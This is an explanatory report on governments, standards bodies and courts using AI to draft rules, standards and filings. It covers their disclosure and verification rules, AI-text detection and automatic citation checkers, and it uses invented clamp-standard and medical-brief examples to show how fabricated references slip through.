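The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious national programme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and government services. AI would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Like the American figures, this estimate comes from the people running the programme, and there appears to be no published comparison of laws made with and without the system.

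Britain has mostly used AI in the stage before drafting. The Scottish government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures, and British officials said the results were nearly identical to those of human analysts. In Sweden, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, a much more limited use than having a model write the law. Legislators' use of chatbots has since become a subject of debate there, and Sandle (2026), in *AI arrives in Parliament*, expects similar debates in Canada.

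Virginia's use of AI is closer to what DOGE intended. In July 2025 the state's governor ordered a review in which AI would scan all state regulations for conflicts with statutes, duplication and needless wording. A contributor to *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, a series on the regulatory law blog Notice & Comment, recommends that federal agencies learn from the state's successes. But Virginia had cut about a quarter of its regulatory requirements before the order, so most of that reduction can't be credited to the new review.

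### Can a model's reasons be the agency's reasons?

No court appears to have ruled on a regulation that an agency admitted drafting with AI, so lawyers argue from older cases. One of the most important concerned the Transportation Department itself, whose road safety agency in 1981 rescinded a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary and capricious in *State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency therefore needs proper reasons for rescinding a rule as well as for writing one.

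*Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) lists the errors that the Court identified in that case. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignore an important part of the problem, contradict its own evidence, or give an explanation too implausible to be put down to a difference of opinion. A model could make any of these mistakes in a long draft, and the rule would be vulnerable no matter who wrote it.

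As in the HHS case, only the reasons an agency gave at the time count, so a justification that staff got from a model after someone sued would not.

The harder case is when a model writes the reasons after officials have chosen the outcome but before they issue the rule. Human staff do this too when a new administration arrives with policies it wants. They write the preamble, and an official adopts it by signing. Courts generally accept this unless the stated reason is a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled on a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary had said he wanted the question to help enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that he had decided first and looked for that reason later. The Court called the reason contrived and sent the decision back.

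A rule is not unlawful just because someone other than an official wrote its text, or wrote it late. The dispute is over whether an official must have thought about the text.

One contributor to the Notice & Comment symposium thinks courts will look only at the final rule. A judge is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if the evidence supports the rule and the agency has explained it coherently and responded to the significant comments. The judge will strike down a rule that fails on any of these points, regardless of how the agency used AI. Courts have been reluctant to question officials about their private thinking since the 1940s, which supports this prediction. The Hennepin County ruling is also consistent with it, since the judge criticised the false citations without having any records of how HHS had drafted the notices.

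The contributor allows an exception where there is an outside reason to suspect that an agency relied too heavily on AI. A general counsel who reportedly wants rules that are "good enough", or a slide listing 12 minutes for 100,000 comments, might be such a reason.

Ascher and Lewis also argue that the process matters. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency adopt a rule only after considering the relevant material that people have submitted. In their view, an official who merely approves a model's output has not considered that material, however good the rule's preamble is. They cite a warning from the federal appeals court in Washington that an agency may breach this duty by relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments. A biased summary from a model would presumably raise the same problem.

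Their second argument is that agencies already have to justify the mathematical models behind their rules, for example by explaining the assumptions. They think an agency should likewise have to explain how it chose, prompted and tested a language model. This is persuasive for SweetREX, because the model's findings determine which sections are deleted unless someone objects. It is weaker for a model that only turns an official's notes into paragraphs, because that use is closer to word processing, which agencies aren't expected to justify.

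Officials also must not have completely closed minds. Ascher and Lewis concede that they know of no challenger who has ever proved that an official's mind was closed, but suggest that a model prompted to defend one outcome might be literally unable to change its mind. The comparison seems doubtful, because the requirement applies to the official who decides, not the tool.

Another contributor to Notice & Comment objects that the 1946 act assumes human reasoning that others can follow, whereas a model's methods are often inscrutable. But judges can't see inside an official's head either, so they rely on the written reasons. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, describe the agency's duty as showing its work, which it can do in writing whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

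The two views lead to different rulings only in a narrow set of cases. Suppose an agency issues a pipeline rule that Gemini drafted in 20 minutes. If the preamble misstates a study or skips a serious objection, the rule could be struck down under either view. If the preamble is sound but no official read the comments or the evidence, a judge who looks only at the result would uphold the rule, and one who accepts Ascher and Lewis's argument might not. Better models will make this situation more common because their drafts will contain fewer visible mistakes.

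The first view is probably the better guide to what most courts will do, since judges would have to break a long habit to investigate how an agency drafted a rule. Ascher and Lewis have the stronger reading of the duty to consider comments, but they call their analysis provisional, and a challenger using it would need evidence that nobody at the agency read the comments. The preamble is public, but that evidence would probably have to come from a leak or from records like the ones Democracy Forward had to sue for.

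## How standards bodies approve texts and restrict AI

The US Transportation Department wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft rule in 30 days. Standards committees work much more slowly. Countries normally have 26 weeks to comment and vote on the full text of a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or from IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. That is plenty of time to find a mistake, but nobody in the process is specifically assigned to look up references.

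Standards bodies have also begun to write widely differing rules on AI. ISO and IEC allow some tools for some tasks. ESTA, an American association that writes standards for entertainment technology such as stage lighting and rigging, bans AI completely. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, participants were still debating in August 2026 whether authors should disclose AI use.

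### From proposal to published standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States. Countries that commit to voting and taking part in a committee's work are called P-members of that committee. The ISO/IEC *Directives* set out the main stages of developing a standard, which can follow an optional period of preliminary study.

| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to move on | Normal time |
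|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of P-members voting, with at least four or five of those in favour naming experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group | No set period |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | Consensus of the P-members, as judged by the chair | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
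| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | The same as at enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects reported errors and publishes | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

Abstentions don't count in any of these votes. A project that takes more than 36 months to reach the approval stage lapses automatically, unless the committee gets an extension of up to a year.

When only P-members vote at the enquiry stage, a draft needs the support of three-quarters of them, because it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 14 P-members vote for a draft and 6 vote against, its 70% support exceeds the required two-thirds, but it fails because 30% of the votes are against it. If five other national bodies also vote in favour, the opposition falls to 6 votes out of 25, or 24%, and the draft passes.

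Some international organisations can comment but not vote, and committees must treat their comments like those of a country. An engineer who finds a mistake will usually have to persuade one of these organisations or a national body to raise it. At the committee stage, the chair and other leaders decide whether an objection has enough support to count as "sustained opposition". If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. The objectors can appeal but have no veto.

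### How a wrong number could pass

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for the clamps that hold heavy lights above a stage. Its experts agree that a sample clamp must hold six times its rated load. One of them uses a chatbot to tidy the draft. The new version has "four times" instead, along with a reference to a laboratory report that does not exist.

P-members vote on the proposal too early to check the standard's text. They are deciding whether the world needs the standard and who will work on it, and they may have only an outline.

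The working group has the best chance of catching the error, because its members know the product and may remember agreeing on six. Many more people read the draft at the committee stage, but a lower test load makes clamps cheaper to produce, so manufacturers have little reason to object. Theatres and safety inspectors have much more reason to object, if their countries have included them. The chair can also skip the committee stage, which would cut eight of the 26 weeks, if the working group's experts agree and doing so wouldn't harm consensus or quality.

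At the enquiry stage, a single country that spots the mistake can't block the draft, which would still pass by 19 votes to 1. But the committee has to respond to the country's comment, so one careful reader would probably be enough to get the number corrected. If each of 20 countries independently had a 10% chance of looking up the laboratory report, there would be about a 12% chance that none of them did. If each had only a 2% chance, the chance that none did would be about 67%.

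After that the text is hard to change. If the committee makes no technical changes after a successful enquiry vote, the draft goes straight to publication. Otherwise it goes to a final vote, during which the committee can't make technical changes except to correct errors introduced while preparing the final draft. The committee's secretary must report those errors before voting ends. A country that notices a wrong number from an earlier draft can vote against the text, but if it passes anyway, ISO and IEC keep the comment for the next review.

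The votes don't establish whether a clamp that passes a test at four times its rated load is safe. Committees sometimes arrange for several laboratories to run the same test and compare results, and the *Directives* pause the project's deadlines while they do so. This is the closest the process comes to checking whether a standard is technically correct, but the rules don't require it at any stage.

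ISO and IEC can correct a published standard if an accidental error could lead people to apply it incorrectly or unsafely. A wrong test load would clearly qualify, but a false reference probably wouldn't unless it affected how people used the standard, so it might stay in the text until the next review. A first edition must be reviewed within five years, and the committee can then confirm the text for up to 12 years at a time.

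A false reference might be in a separate Technical Report rather than in the standard itself. A committee can use such a report to explain the reasons for a requirement, and approving it takes only a simple majority of the P-members voting. The report containing the evidence for a number can therefore pass with less support than the standard containing the number.

### ISO and IEC sort tools by licence

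Version 2.0 (2026) of ISO/IEC's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for IEC and ISO* technical committees divides AI tools into three classes. Individual tools are ones members obtain themselves, whether free, open-source or paid. Member-licensed tools come from a national body under a secure business licence. ISO/IEC-licensed tools come from the two organisations' central offices and include software built into the online platform where committees write standards.

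| Task | Individual tools | Member-licensed tools | ISO/IEC-licensed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improving or translating emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording, transcribing or translating meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting, editing or formatting a draft's text | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data for a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
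| Translating a draft to help people understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means that the answer may depend on trials by national bodies and on later decisions.

Under these rules, a committee member may ask a personal ChatGPT account what test loads other standards use for clamps, but may not ask it to correct the draft's grammar. The classes make more sense as protection for copyright and confidential material, which members must not put into unlicensed tools, than as a safeguard for accuracy, since research is more likely than a grammar check to bring in a false reference. They fit that purpose only roughly, because an open-source model that runs on a member's own computer counts as an individual tool, although the draft would never leave the machine.

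Editing can also change what a standard requires. By convention, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and a tool smoothing a sentence could easily replace one with the other.

The table doesn't mention writing new clauses. Elsewhere, the guidance bans AI-generated text and images from ISO and IEC content, unless they come from tools that the central offices or a national body provide "as permitted". This exception seems to allow a licensed tool to write part of a standard. Members may not use AI as a substitute for attending meetings or making decisions.

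Members must verify what the licensed tools produce, and must check the sources when they use any tool for research. ISO/IEC don't say how thorough these checks should be, and don't ask members to record them or to mark the passages a model wrote or edited, so the rest of the committee couldn't know that a chatbot had worked on the sentence about clamps. The person who chose to use the tool is the one who must verify its output, and automation bias makes that person a weak safeguard.

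Little has changed for IEC committees, because IEC (2024) already allowed text from AI tools that its own secretariat provided. The change is much larger for ISO committees. In March 2025, ISO told them not to use AI-generated text or images in any ISO content. It tolerated tools such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepL for information only, and members could not run a draft through the grammar checker Grammarly. An employer's licence made no difference, because only ISO's own licences counted.

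ISO had no licensed tools to offer committees at the time, but said this might change. Version 2.0 therefore looks more like a planned next step than a reversal. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) announced that version in June, 15 months after the stricter ISO text.

### ESTA's complete ban

ESTA's Technical Standards Council approved its AI ban on 28 January 2026. The policy, ESTA (2026), bars participants from using AI to write any part of a draft standard, to form or support an opinion on one, or to justify a vote. They also may not submit a draft to an AI tool "for any purpose whatsoever". The ban covers members of the public who comment as well as voters.

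ESTA argues, with good reason, that consensus depends on people's own understanding, judgement and even bias. Agreement among ten committee members is much stronger evidence that a view is sound if they reached it separately than if they all asked the same model. A ban could also spare committees from answering large numbers of AI-generated comments, each of which might take a minute to produce and an hour to investigate.

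But the ban also rules out using AI to check for errors. In the test on German-language cancer guidelines, models found a faulty risk formula that human reviewers had missed. An ESTA member could not run a similar check on the clamp standard, even if a person then verified every suspected error.

ESTA also defines AI broadly, to include any machine or process that performs activities "normally thought to require human intelligence". Read literally, that covers translation software, spelling checkers and perhaps calculators. ESTA presumably doesn't intend to ban all of these, but participants have to guess which tools are allowed.

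ESTA's enforcement relies on trust at first. If ESTA suspects that someone used AI, it asks for an explanation. It also uses detection software to look for "AI fingerprints", which it defines as patterns that positively identify a text as AI-generated. If it finds them in a comment or in the reasons for a vote, it dismisses the comment or vote "irrevocably", although the participant can appeal.

ESTA dismisses a comment written with AI help even if the comment is correct. Suppose a rigging engineer notices that a draft standard requires clamps to hold only four times their rated load, and asks ChatGPT to help write the objection. ESTA could discard the objection and publish the wrong number. A letter explaining that the objector broke the AI policy might satisfy ANSI's rule on answering objectors, but it would leave the safety question unanswered. ESTA could fix this by having a committee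 member look into the technical point even when it dismisses the comment.

### Can anyone tell that a model wrote a comment?

Experienced readers often think they can recognise AI text. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) lists some signs in emails to IETF groups. The sender praises the previous message too warmly, uses odd geometric terms such as "seam", or writes long, dense messages and never asks what anyone else meant. Some replies arrive faster than a person could have written them.

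Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, and Chong Feng wrote the paper after a disagreement. Farrell had recognised AI wording in Feng's messages and stopped engaging with them. Feng, who is not a native English speaker, reads the original messages, decides what to say, has an AI assistant write it in English and then corrects the draft, sometimes several times, until it matches the intended meaning. The messages therefore expressed Feng's own position, although Farrell was right that a model had produced the wording.

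Detection software has the same limitation. It can estimate whether the wording looks like a model's, but it can't establish who did the thinking.

Detection software can also flag writing by people who used no AI. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but they made very few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. Newer detectors may be much better, but a standards body should test its own software on second-language writing before it dismisses anyone's vote.

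Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false accusations. Suppose a body receives 200 comments, 20 of them written by models, and its detector catches 18 of those 20. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 180 comments that people wrote, or about four, then roughly one in six flagged comments is human-written. If it wrongly flags 10%, 18 of the 36 flagged comments are human-written. ESTA's practice of asking for an explanation should help, but people will find it hard to prove that they wrote something unaided unless they kept their earlier drafts.

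A participant who wants to hide AI use can rewrite the obvious phrases, so detection works best against people who are careless or see nothing wrong with using AI. Farrell and Feng also expect these signs to become less reliable as the tools improve, but they disagree about whether it would be good if the signs disappeared.

### The IETF's unfinished disclosure rule

The IETF publishes its standards in a series of documents called RFCs. Brian Carpenter, of the University of Auckland, has proposed rules on who should count as the author of an RFC, including guidelines on AI. Authors would be responsible for everything a model wrote, and could not list the model as an author. Using AI to correct grammar or translate a draft would be no different in principle from using a spelling checker.

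Carpenter has gradually weakened the rule on disclosing AI use. In the May 2026 version, *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (2026), authors "must" disclose when AI created a substantial part of the document. On 9 June he changed this to "is expected to be disclosed". The 3 August version, *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026), keeps the softer wording and lists whether to include the rule at all as an open issue.

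In June, Carpenter (2026) asked the chairs of the group that handles RFC policy to consider adopting his proposal, but the August version was still a personal draft. It expires on 4 February 2027 unless he renews or replaces it. Even if the group approves the proposal, the branches of the RFC series could define exceptions to it.

The rule would also apply only to the final text submitted for publication. An author could have a model write an early version, let a working group discuss it for a year without knowing that a model wrote it, and disclose the model's role only after the people best placed to check the text had finished reading it.

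A more basic objection is that people will lie about using AI. Levine (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, expects this of the people whose drafts suffer most from AI. He argues that some don't know enough English to understand the rule, and others have a reason to hide their AI use, such as an employer who pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. He doesn't oppose the rule, but wants the IETF to prepare for people who don't comply.

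This objection is strong against relying on disclosure to keep out bad drafts, but weaker against disclosure in general, because honest authors can still help reviewers decide which passages need the closest reading. A disclosure rule also makes it easier to act against someone who breaks it, if somebody can prove the violation. Courts have similarly been harsher on lawyers who concealed false citations than on those who admitted them.

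In the IETF discussion that Farrell and Feng summarise, some participants also warned that newcomers may not know the rule, and that disclosures could become as common and as widely ignored as cookie notices. The second problem will probably get worse as more people write with AI. If nearly every draft carries the same sentence about AI assistance, reviewers will learn nothing from it.

IETF discussion of AI began with a strong presumption against it, according to *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026) from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Over about two years, the discussion shifted towards accepting that the IETF may be unable to prevent AI use, and then to suggestions that careful use might be beneficial. APNIC adds that many regulations refer to IETF standards, so any rules on AI-generated text in regulation might eventually affect RFCs as well.

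### The three approaches side by side

| | ISO and IEC | ESTA | Carpenter's proposal for RFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies now | Applies now | Personal draft, August 2026 |
| Research with a personal chatbot | Allowed, if the member checks the sources | Banned if it informs a draft, comment or vote | Allowed |
| Editing a draft with a personal chatbot | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| AI writing a substantial part | Only with licensed tools, as permitted | Banned | Allowed, with disclosure expected |
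| Stated penalty | None | Dismissal of the comment or vote | None |

In the clamp example, the member who pasted the draft into a chatbot would have broken the rules at ISO and at ESTA. Carpenter's proposal would allow the member to tidy the text with the chatbot, but any listed author would be answerable for the wrong number and the false reference. The RFC series has an advantage here because it puts authors' names on the front page. Carpenter notes that some other standards bodies always remove authors' names when they adopt a document, so readers don't know whom to ask about a doubtful source.

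An ISO member could also introduce the same errors with a licensed tool, which the limits on tools allow. The member would then have breached only the duty to verify the result. How carefully members verify results probably affects accuracy more than which tool they use.

### Engineering codes and what members actually do

An organisation's AI rules for one kind of document may not apply to its standards. Carpenter's May draft cites the engineering association IEEE as having a strict AI policy, but that policy is for authors of IEEE journal articles. It doesn't establish what IEEE requires of the committees that write its standards, such as the Wi-Fi standard.

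American organisations that write codes and standards are increasingly interested in using AI to work faster. ANSI scheduled a discussion on faster standards development for its July 2026 conference, with leaders from several organisations, including the International Code Council, whose model building codes many American states and cities adopt, and ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products. Another session was to cover how standards developers use AI and other methods to speed up their work "without sacrificing rigor".

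The three policies above set out what these bodies require, but none comes with figures on how many members use AI, how many follow the rules or how many errors the checks have caught. ESTA could publish how many comments it has dismissed and how many appeals have succeeded, which would give some idea of how often it wrongly accuses people.

It is also hard to tell from published standards whether AI introduced an error. When ISO or IEC corrects a standard, it issues a list of the changes, but the *Directives* don't require the list to explain how each error arose. A correction from "four times" to "six times" would look the same whether a chatbot had changed the number or an editor had mistyped it.

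## Proposals to make drafters show their sources

The standards bodies' rules on AI don't make drafters show that anyone opened the sources. Some courts have begun to ask for this, and two lawyers argue that US agencies already owe the public something similar. The proposals include requiring drafters to disclose their use of AI, certify that a person checked the citations, keep prompts and drafts, attach to each claim the passage that supports it, or run the document through an automatic checker.

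An invented brief will help to compare them. A patient is suing a hospital that gave her selvorin, and her lawyer's draft contains this paragraph:

> A hospital must warn patients about the risks of selvorin, as the court held in *Alder v. Northgate*. The warning must be in writing, according to our state's supreme court in *Pell v. Corran*. A hospital that gives no warning owes damages even to a patient who would have taken the drug anyway, under *Hask v. Drey*.

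The first citation, *Alder*, is fabricated. The second, *Pell*, is a real case but is misattributed. A trial court in another state decided it, so it isn't binding here. The citation to *Hask* is correct, but the judges decided only whether the patient had sued in time, so the case doesn't support the claim about damages. The lawyer also left out *Quill v. Marsh*, in which the state's supreme court allowed hospitals to leave the warning to the surgeon.

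### Certifying that the authorities exist

Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida added this wording in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), No. SC2026-0673. Signers already had to represent that they had read the document, believed there were good grounds for it and were not filing it to cause delay.

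The promise about good grounds is limited to the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise has no such limit, so a lawyer who cited *Alder* and honestly believed it existed would still break it. The usual duty of candour covers only knowing violations. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, Florida judges may reprimand the signer, strike out the document, dismiss the case or order payment of costs. The rule also applies to people without lawyers.

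This promise has two gaps. It applies only to legal authorities, so a brief that cited a nonexistent selvorin trial would not break it, though the brief might break the promise about good grounds. It also may not cover *Hask*, where the reference is accurate but the claim attached to it is not, because a judge could reasonably read "accurately cited" either way.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) closes the second gap. If someone has used generative AI to prepare a document, the court expects the person responsible to have confirmed that the authorities "exist and support the proposition stated", that any evidence cited exists, and that chronologies are accurate. But the court does not ask for a signed statement, and it expects these checks only of people who used AI.

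The New South Wales Supreme Court's practice note, reproduced in the District Court of NSW's *District Court General Practice Note 2*, requires lawyers who use generative AI for written arguments to include a statement in the text verifying that the citations exist and are accurate. They must also verify that the citations are relevant to the proceedings, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. Relevance is a weaker test than support. *Hask* involved a patient suing a hospital, so a lawyer could truthfully call it relevant while citing it for a point of law it doesn't support.

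Mondaq's *Generative AI and a New Era of Legal Technology Governance* adds that New South Wales lawyers must do this verification by hand, without generative AI. There is good reason for this rule because a model may wrongly confirm that information is accurate, as the Federal Court of Australia warns. Clayton Utz's *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* finds that courts throughout Australia expect people to verify AI output. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges also require verification, including from people without lawyers, and threaten sanctions that could end a case.

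### Disclosing the use of AI

Other American courts require filers to disclose their use of AI. The Civil Justice Council quotes two examples. In the federal court for northern Texas, anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge can ask which parts were prepared with it. In eastern Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires filers who use it to identify the AI-written portions, the tool and how they used it, and to certify that every citation is accurate. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires all filers to certify whether they used AI, including those who did not.

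Miami-Dade County briefly had one of the most detailed disclosure rules. The first version took effect in January 2026. Benjamin, one of the county's judges, defended the rule in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, arguing that courts were reinforcing lawyers' longstanding duties and not prohibiting AI. The second version, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), was signed on 19 May. It required anyone who used generative AI to write part of a filing to certify that they had verified every citation, along with any quotations, paraphrases, facts and legal analysis the AI had drafted. Grammar edits and routine research on AI legal platforms were exempt.

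The Supreme Court of Florida found that local orders had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations", and barred the state's courts from requiring disclosure or certification of AI use. Those courts may still warn people about AI and its risks. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded that circuit's own rule on 1 June, after 27 days. The Supreme Court of Florida has no power over federal judges, so a lawyer in Orlando may have to disclose AI use in federal court but not in state court.

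When the statewide rule replaced the Miami certificate, Florida lost a check on paraphrases and legal analysis. A lawyer who signed the certificate would have been vouching for the claim about *Hask*. But only people who admitted using AI had to sign it, while the statewide rule also applies to a lawyer who copies a fake case from someone else's brief.

In England, the Civil Justice Council published its final report in October 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council decided against requiring lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments or name their tools. The council recommends that witnesses declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. It recommends that experts declare whether AI generated or influenced the substance of their reports and, if so, give enough detail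 for the other side to test the evidence. A rule committee would have to draft the proposed practice direction.

The declarations for witnesses have a different purpose from the American ones. The working group wants evidence to be in the witness's own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). These declarations would not address the problem in *Alder*. The declarations for experts might help with false references, because expert reports often cite studies. The Civil Justice Council mentions a survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role. It also mentions an American expert who drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information.

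The Federal Court of Australia also concentrates on evidence. For example, a witness who relies on an AI summary must disclose it at the start of the document. Singapore's courts don't require a declaration unless they ask for one. Canada, New Zealand and Hong Kong have also issued guidance on AI in court, according to the Civil Justice Council.

### Keeping records and explaining the method

The Federal Court of Australia expects anyone who uses AI to be able to tell it which AI they used, how and for what purpose. It does not require them to keep their prompts, but few people could answer accurately months later without them. Judges in New South Wales may ask filers how they verified a document, according to the Supreme Court of NSW's *Guidelines Gen AI*. Mondaq reports that experts there must keep detailed records of their AI use.

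The Civil Justice Council saw a related problem with witness statements. If lawyers don't have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews, a statement written with AI could be misleading and nobody would have a record to check it against.

For US agencies, Ascher and Lewis derive four minimum standards from existing law:

- An agency should explain how it chose, prompted and validated a language model and why it considers the results reliable. With mathematical models, agencies already owe a "full analytical defense" of any part that someone challenges.
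- Officials should examine the relevant data and reason about the problem themselves. If they merely approve a course of action that a model chose, a court may find their stated reasons contrived.
- People should put independent effort into reviewing public comments.
- Staff should not prejudge the outcome, including through the way they prompt the model.

Ascher and Lewis describe these standards as a minimum. They wrote the standards for agencies that hand nearly all the work to a model, a scenario they accept may be unrealistic, and they leave lighter uses for later. They don't specify how many sources anyone has to open or how long a review should take.

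Only the first standard would produce an explanation that outsiders could examine. If HHS drafted its notices on teenage pregnancy with AI, the standard would have required it to describe how it validated the references, and trying to answer honestly would probably have led someone to look them up. But HHS has never confirmed using AI. An agency that hides its use of a model won't explain how it prompted one, so this standard also needs a disclosure rule.

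### A source record for each claim

A claim-level source record lists, for each statement, the source document, the passage relied on and the person who checked the statement against that passage. For the brief's last sentence, the record would require the passage in *Hask* that awards damages to a patient who would have taken the drug anyway. *Hask* has no such passage, so an honest checker would have to leave the entry blank.

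None of the court rules above requires a record this detailed. The closest existing requirements are in orders against people who had already filed false citations. In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, listed in Charlotin's database, a federal judge in Montana ordered a man without a lawyer to file a hard copy of every authority he cited. The copies would show that the cases exist, but the judge would still have to find the right passages. The Georgia lawyer must swear that he has checked every citation, but his statement names only the checker and does not identify any passage.

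People can also produce false copies. When the judge in *Mata* demanded the missing decisions, the lawyers gave him excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. A useful record therefore needs a link to a database or publisher that the drafter doesn't control.

The record would let the next reader check a claim much faster. A judge with a page number and a quoted passage can compare the passage with the claim in a minute or two, instead of reading the whole opinion. But a passage that merely sounds right could make readers less careful, as seems to have happened in the trial with dermatology physicians, so they should still read the text around it. Guideline panels that use GRADE already keep part of such a record, and the planned GIN checklist would be a good place to ask for the rest.

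### How automatic checkers work

A checker extracts the references from a document and splits each into parts, such as the case name, volume, page, court and year. It then looks up the volume and page, or a medical paper's identifier, in a database. For *Alder*, it would find either nothing or a different case at that page.

The software has to compare names as well as numbers, because a model can attach an invented name to a real number. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. But a simple comparison of names can fail. Suppose the database lists *Pell v. Corran Health Trust*, and the checker divides the number of words two names share by the total number of distinct words in them, ignoring the "v." The brief's correct short form, *Pell v. Corran*, shares two words out of four and scores 50%. The invented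 *Adams v. Corran Health Trust* shares three out of five and scores 60%. No cut-off accepts the real case and rejects the fake, so a good checker also compares other details, such as the date and the court, which would reveal the error in *Pell*.

*Hask* would pass all of these tests. To catch it, the software has to fetch the opinion, split it into passages and pick the ones closest in meaning to the brief's claim. It then uses a language model to check whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it. This model can make the same mistakes as a drafting model, such as taking the losing side's argument for the ruling. The check also needs the opinion's full text, which free databases may not have.

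Some accuracy figures come from the people who built the software, as in the Columbia University audit. Badalova and Mayr compared checking tools and found that RefChecker caught the most bad references, but only about 47% of its flags were right.

Even that 47% depends on the test's unusually high share of bad references, nearly one in three. At the same error rates, only about one flag in 50 would be right in a document with three bad references out of 300. In an independent test on legal briefs by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found most of the planted errors, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

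Vendors' claims are harder to assess. Charlotin has developed a checker called PelAIkan from his database of court decisions and offers demonstrations of it. He illustrates it with reports on individual cases, and some of these reports found errors that the court had not established. The reports don't show how often the checker raises a false alarm or misses a fake.

No court named here requires such a check before it accepts a filing. The closest example is ACL's search of its accepted papers before publishing them. In New South Wales, a lawyer could run an AI checker as an extra precaution but couldn't rely on it.

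### The brief under each proposal

| Proposal | *Alder* (fabricated) | *Pell* (misattributed) | *Hask* (unsupporting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use, as in northern Texas | No | No | No |
| Certify that authorities exist and are accurately cited, as in Florida | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Confirm that they support the claim, as in the Federal Court of Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep prompts and drafts | No | No | No |
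| Record a passage and a checker for each claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic lookup | Yes | Yes, if it compares courts | No |
| Automatic lookup and comparison with the text | Yes | Yes, if it compares courts | Usually |

The table shows what each proposal would catch before filing if people followed it. Disclosure could prompt the judge or the hospital's lawyers to look harder, but it doesn't identify errors. Prompts and drafts are mainly useful after filing, when a court wants to know whether a lawyer was careless or dishonest.

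None of the proposals would reveal that *Quill* is missing, because they all start from the citations in the draft. A log might show that the model had found *Quill* and the lawyer had deleted it, but only if somebody read the log. Otherwise the court depends on the lawyer's duty to disclose the case or on the hospital's lawyers finding it.

### Objections and replies

Many lawyers think the new rules only repeat duties they already have. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" to see Florida's promise in writing and asked whether it should go without saying. The Civil Justice Council points out that English lawyers who rely on fictitious cases already breach their professional duties, and that judges can already order them to pay costs or refer them to a regulator. This is a good argument against a rule that applies only to lawyers and changes only the wording,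 but it is weaker against Florida's rule, which covers people who have no professional duties and removes the excuse that the signer believed the case was real.

Certificates can also become routine. A firm can put the Miami wording in its template, and people may stop reading it. *Mata* is strong evidence for this objection, since LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without looking up a single case. A certificate still makes it easier to punish someone later, but to make people check beforehand, a rule should require something they can't easily supply without opening the source, such as the page and the passage.

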